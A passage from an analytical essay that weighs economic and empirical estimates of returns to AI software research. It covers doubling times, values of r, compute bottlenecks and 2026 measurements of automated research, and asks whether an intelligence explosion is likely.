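| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | Infinitely many doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 24.6 years | never |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 10 years | never |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.3 years | 9.2 years |
| 2.0 | 0.71 | 3.3 years | 3.4 years |

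When r is above 1, the doubling times form a converging series, as the gaps in Modis's "exponential" did. Some limit must stop the growth before the end of the series. If software can improve only a thousandfold, the explosion stops after ten doublings. With r = 2, those doublings would still take little more than three years, so a ceiling matters to the argument only if it is low.

The threshold of r = 1 is also less important than it looks. If the first doubling takes a year, an r of 1.2 saves less than four years over the first ten doublings, compared with steady growth. A low r can still allow dramatic change if automation makes research much faster at the start. With r = 0.8 and a first doubling of five weeks, ten doublings take about two and a half years. Each doubling takes longer than the last, but few people living through those years would notice the slowdown.

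### Estimates of r for software

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) measured returns in several kinds of software. The best data, from the chess program Stockfish, gave a return of 0.825, which is too low for an explosion.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares that figure with three other sets of estimates. In 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought estimated that r was between 1 and 4, and Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimated it at 1.2. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made separate estimates for language models and computer vision. The SAT solvers in the table are programs that search for variable values that make a logical formula true.

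| Source | Software | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer vision | | 0.82–2.42 |
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Reinforcement learning | | 0.46–3.67 |
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | SAT solvers | | 1.28–6.90 |
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Linear programming | | 0.25–3.10 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | | 1–4 |
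| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of these ranges include 1, so the data are compatible with both accelerating and slowing growth. No range lies wholly below 1, so none of them shows that diminishing returns rule out an explosion.

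However, the estimates may be too high. Tadepalli, like Eth and Davidson, divides the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research input. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho warn that this shortcut probably overstates returns in computer chess by a lot. The shortcut attributes all the progress to the measured researchers, including any that came from elsewhere. The figure of about 5 for chips comes from the same kind of division, applied to Bloom and colleagues' data.

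The numerator of r, the rate at which AI software becomes more efficient, is also poorly known. Tadepalli draws on four estimates, which range from 0.09 to 1.17 a year in logarithmic terms. Dividing them by a growth rate of 0.86 for research staff gives values of r from 0.1 to 1.4.

The lowest estimate comes from Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who rebuilt older AI designs with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but a factor of about 2,700 came from changes whose benefit depends on the size of the model, leaving only 2.6-fold from improvements that work at any size. If these results hold generally, much of what looks like software progress would have brought little benefit without ever larger training runs, and an intelligence explosion on a fixed stock of chips would soon run out of efficiency gains.

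*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) suggests a less discouraging reading, in which developers may have found methods suited to large scale because they were scaling up. If the supply of chips had been fixed, researchers would have had more reason to look for other methods, but past data can't show how many they would have found.

### Can researchers replace experiments?

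AI research needs people or machines to think of experiments and computing power to run them. More researchers might make up for a shortage of chips by designing experiments more carefully, choosing better ones or running them on small models. They might instead produce more ideas than they have the computing power to test.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that the answer changes the condition for an explosion. It turns on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing, the same kind of measure that Nordhaus used for the whole economy:

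- If the elasticity is above 1, growth accelerates when r is above 1, as in the simple model.
- If it is exactly 1, growth accelerates when r multiplied by labour's share of research is above 1.
- If it is below 1, growth accelerates only when φ is above 1, which means that ideas become easier to find as software improves.

When the elasticity is below 1, a fixed supply of chips caps research effort. If the elasticity is 0.5 and a lab starts with equal amounts of labour and computing, equally weighted, adding unlimited researchers can only double its effective effort. Whitfill and Wu think it fairly implausible that φ exceeds 1, because a constant number of human researchers would then have been enough to set off an explosion without any AI.

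The middle case is also hard to meet, because an r of 1.2 is enough only if labour accounts for more than 83% of research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of training AI models. If research has a similar split, r would have to exceed 3, higher than any central estimate in the table.

To estimate the elasticity, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how the ratio of computing to staff changed as computing became cheaper relative to salaries. When they used raw computing, the elasticity was 2.58, so labour and computing are good substitutes. When they allowed for experiments needing more computing as leading models grow, it was −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no sense in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from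 zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

The two results can't both be right, and the data are too weak to show which one is wrong. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing in most years, so they assumed that it was always a third of training computing. The second estimate holds training computing constant, so under this assumption research computing is constant too, and only the number of staff varies. The estimate therefore provides little evidence on whether researchers can replace experiments, and Whitfill and Wu warn that it in particular could be badly wrong. The first estimate has a different weakness, because firms were scaling up their models throughout the period and would probably have used more computing per employee whatever it cost.

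The number of chips need not stay fixed. Better AI can earn more money, which pays for more chips, which help produce better AI. Cunningham and colleagues include such loops in a larger model, where they can cause acceleration even if the software loop alone is too weak. This is close to Alexander's suggestion that AI would let money buy researchers. Acceleration through these loops would be slower than a software explosion because it requires building factories and power stations.

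### A task that AI cannot do

The simple model treats research labour as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli points out that, under this model, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

Tadepalli's own model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, how much of that work a given amount of computing can do. Both must improve fast enough for an intelligence explosion. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, the fixed stock of chips must spread the same amount of labour over more tasks.

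Efficiency and capability each have their own r, and the lower one decides the outcome. Tadepalli estimates r at 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. In 200,000 simulations that drew every input at random from its plausible range, both values exceeded 1 in 49% of cases. Tadepalli warns against reading this figure as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on ranges chosen to span noisy historical evidence. Efficiency had the lower r in 80% of cases, which is a more robust result.

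That ranking may depend on a generous measure of capability. Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's time horizons and task lengths, and calculates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work still left to people. The calculation uses horizons at 50% reliability. The 80% horizon grows just as fast in METR's tests, but in OpenAI's records of real research it appears to be doubling only about every year and a half. With that growth rate and Tadepalli's other baseline values, the return for capability falls from 3.45 to about 0.8, which is too low for an explosion. The OpenAI figures are rough and cover a few months, so this result is more a reason to doubt the ranking than a new estimate.

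The model also omits the need for computing power to run experiments, which could prevent an intelligence explosion. It counts AI with better research judgement than any human only as a gain in efficiency, which could understate the chance of an explosion.

### The feedback in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback was already strong enough by September 2026. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that would continue without any growth in human labour, chips or other outside inputs. It requires:

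return to research × gain in research effort per unit of capability × gain in capability per unit of software efficiency > 1

They measure capability with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. They set the return to research at 1, because software efficiency and research inputs both seem to have roughly tripled each year. They set the last term at 6.5, based on the historical relationship between computing and index scores. The condition then holds if one extra point on the index raises research effort by at least 15%.

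Cunningham and colleagues estimated how much a point was worth by comparing two models 16 points apart, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8. Studies from around the time of the earlier model's release found no clear gain in engineers' productivity from AI, while Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point. They think the reported gain is very likely too high, and labour is only part of research, so the true figure should be lower still. They conclude that the feedback was not yet strong enough but seemed to be strengthening.

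This conclusion could easily change. The 9% is an average over the whole period, but the threshold applies to the next point. If the entire fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, each would have been worth about 19%, which is above the threshold. The return to research is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of annual efficiency gains as high as tenfold, which would lower the threshold to about 7%, below even the 9% average. However, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI rose a hundredfold in six months. If research inputs are growing that much faster than the calculation assumes, the return is lower and the threshold is higher.

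For a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic sorted its research on its models into 378 kinds of task and weighted each by the time people spent on it. Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, though Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. This is very fast automation, but it implies a modest speed-up so far. Even if the 26% had needed no human time, the same staff could have done only about 35% more work.

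METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier is more impressive. But Anthropic's budget and computing were also growing quickly, and Naam argues that such inputs explain much of the acceleration. If he is right, much of it came from outside inputs, which a self-sustaining acceleration would have to do without. Even a confirmed doubling of pace would therefore leave the strength of the feedback unknown.

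Full automation wouldn't guarantee an intelligence explosion either. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without help. Such a system would fit Good's description of a machine that designs machines. But if r were below 1, each successor would take longer to arrive than the last, or would be a smaller improvement.

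Cunningham and colleagues also describe a "growth spurt", an acceleration that would look like the beginning of an intelligence explosion but then stall. Suppose that two programs each use half of the computing needed for a job, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that program becomes infinitely efficient, the job still needs half as much computing as before. They expect AI to help most where a computer can easily check the result, such as making code run faster, but some of those tasks have little room for improvement. For example, a program that already runs at 50% of the best possible efficiency can become at most twice as efficient.

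### Limits of people and limits of problems

Whether a critique of the trend also counts against an intelligence explosion depends largely on whether it attributes the limit to human researchers or to the problems they study. Having machines do the research may remove a human limit but will not remove one set by the problems themselves.

Benjamin Jones's burden of knowledge is mainly a human limit. People spend more years in training because each of them has to start from nothing, but a company can copy a trained AI system. Price's limit on the number of scientists and the slowdown in population growth are also human limits. The failure of the doomsday equation is still a warning, because the equation, like the intelligence explosion, relied on a feedback loop, and that loop worked only until richer people chose to have fewer children. The loop behind an intelligence explosion might also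 weaken if companies use more efficient AI to serve customers instead of running more automated researchers.

Huebner's count of innovations may or may not be evidence against an intelligence explosion, because he could not tell whether the limit lay in the human brain or in the supply of worthwhile inventions. If worthwhile inventions are running out, AI will run out of them too, including improvements to AI itself.

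Modis's evidence is mostly about the trend. We can't infer anything about r for software from whether the milestones peaked in 1990 or 2016, or merely reflect what people remember. His general claim that all growth has a ceiling applies to an intelligence explosion, but defenders of the idea accept this claim. Their argument requires room for perhaps ten or twenty doublings of software efficiency, and Modis doesn't estimate how many remain.

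The economists' work bears most directly on the mechanism because β and λ determine whether the feedback accelerates. The same method yields an r of about 5 for chip density but about a third for the US economy, so automated research could speed up in one field and slow down in another. An explosion in AI software could begin without one in the wider economy, particularly if the gains were confined to work that computers can check. Nordhaus's tests measure whether productivity and wages are growing faster, so they would not detect a software explosion until it began to change other industries' output.
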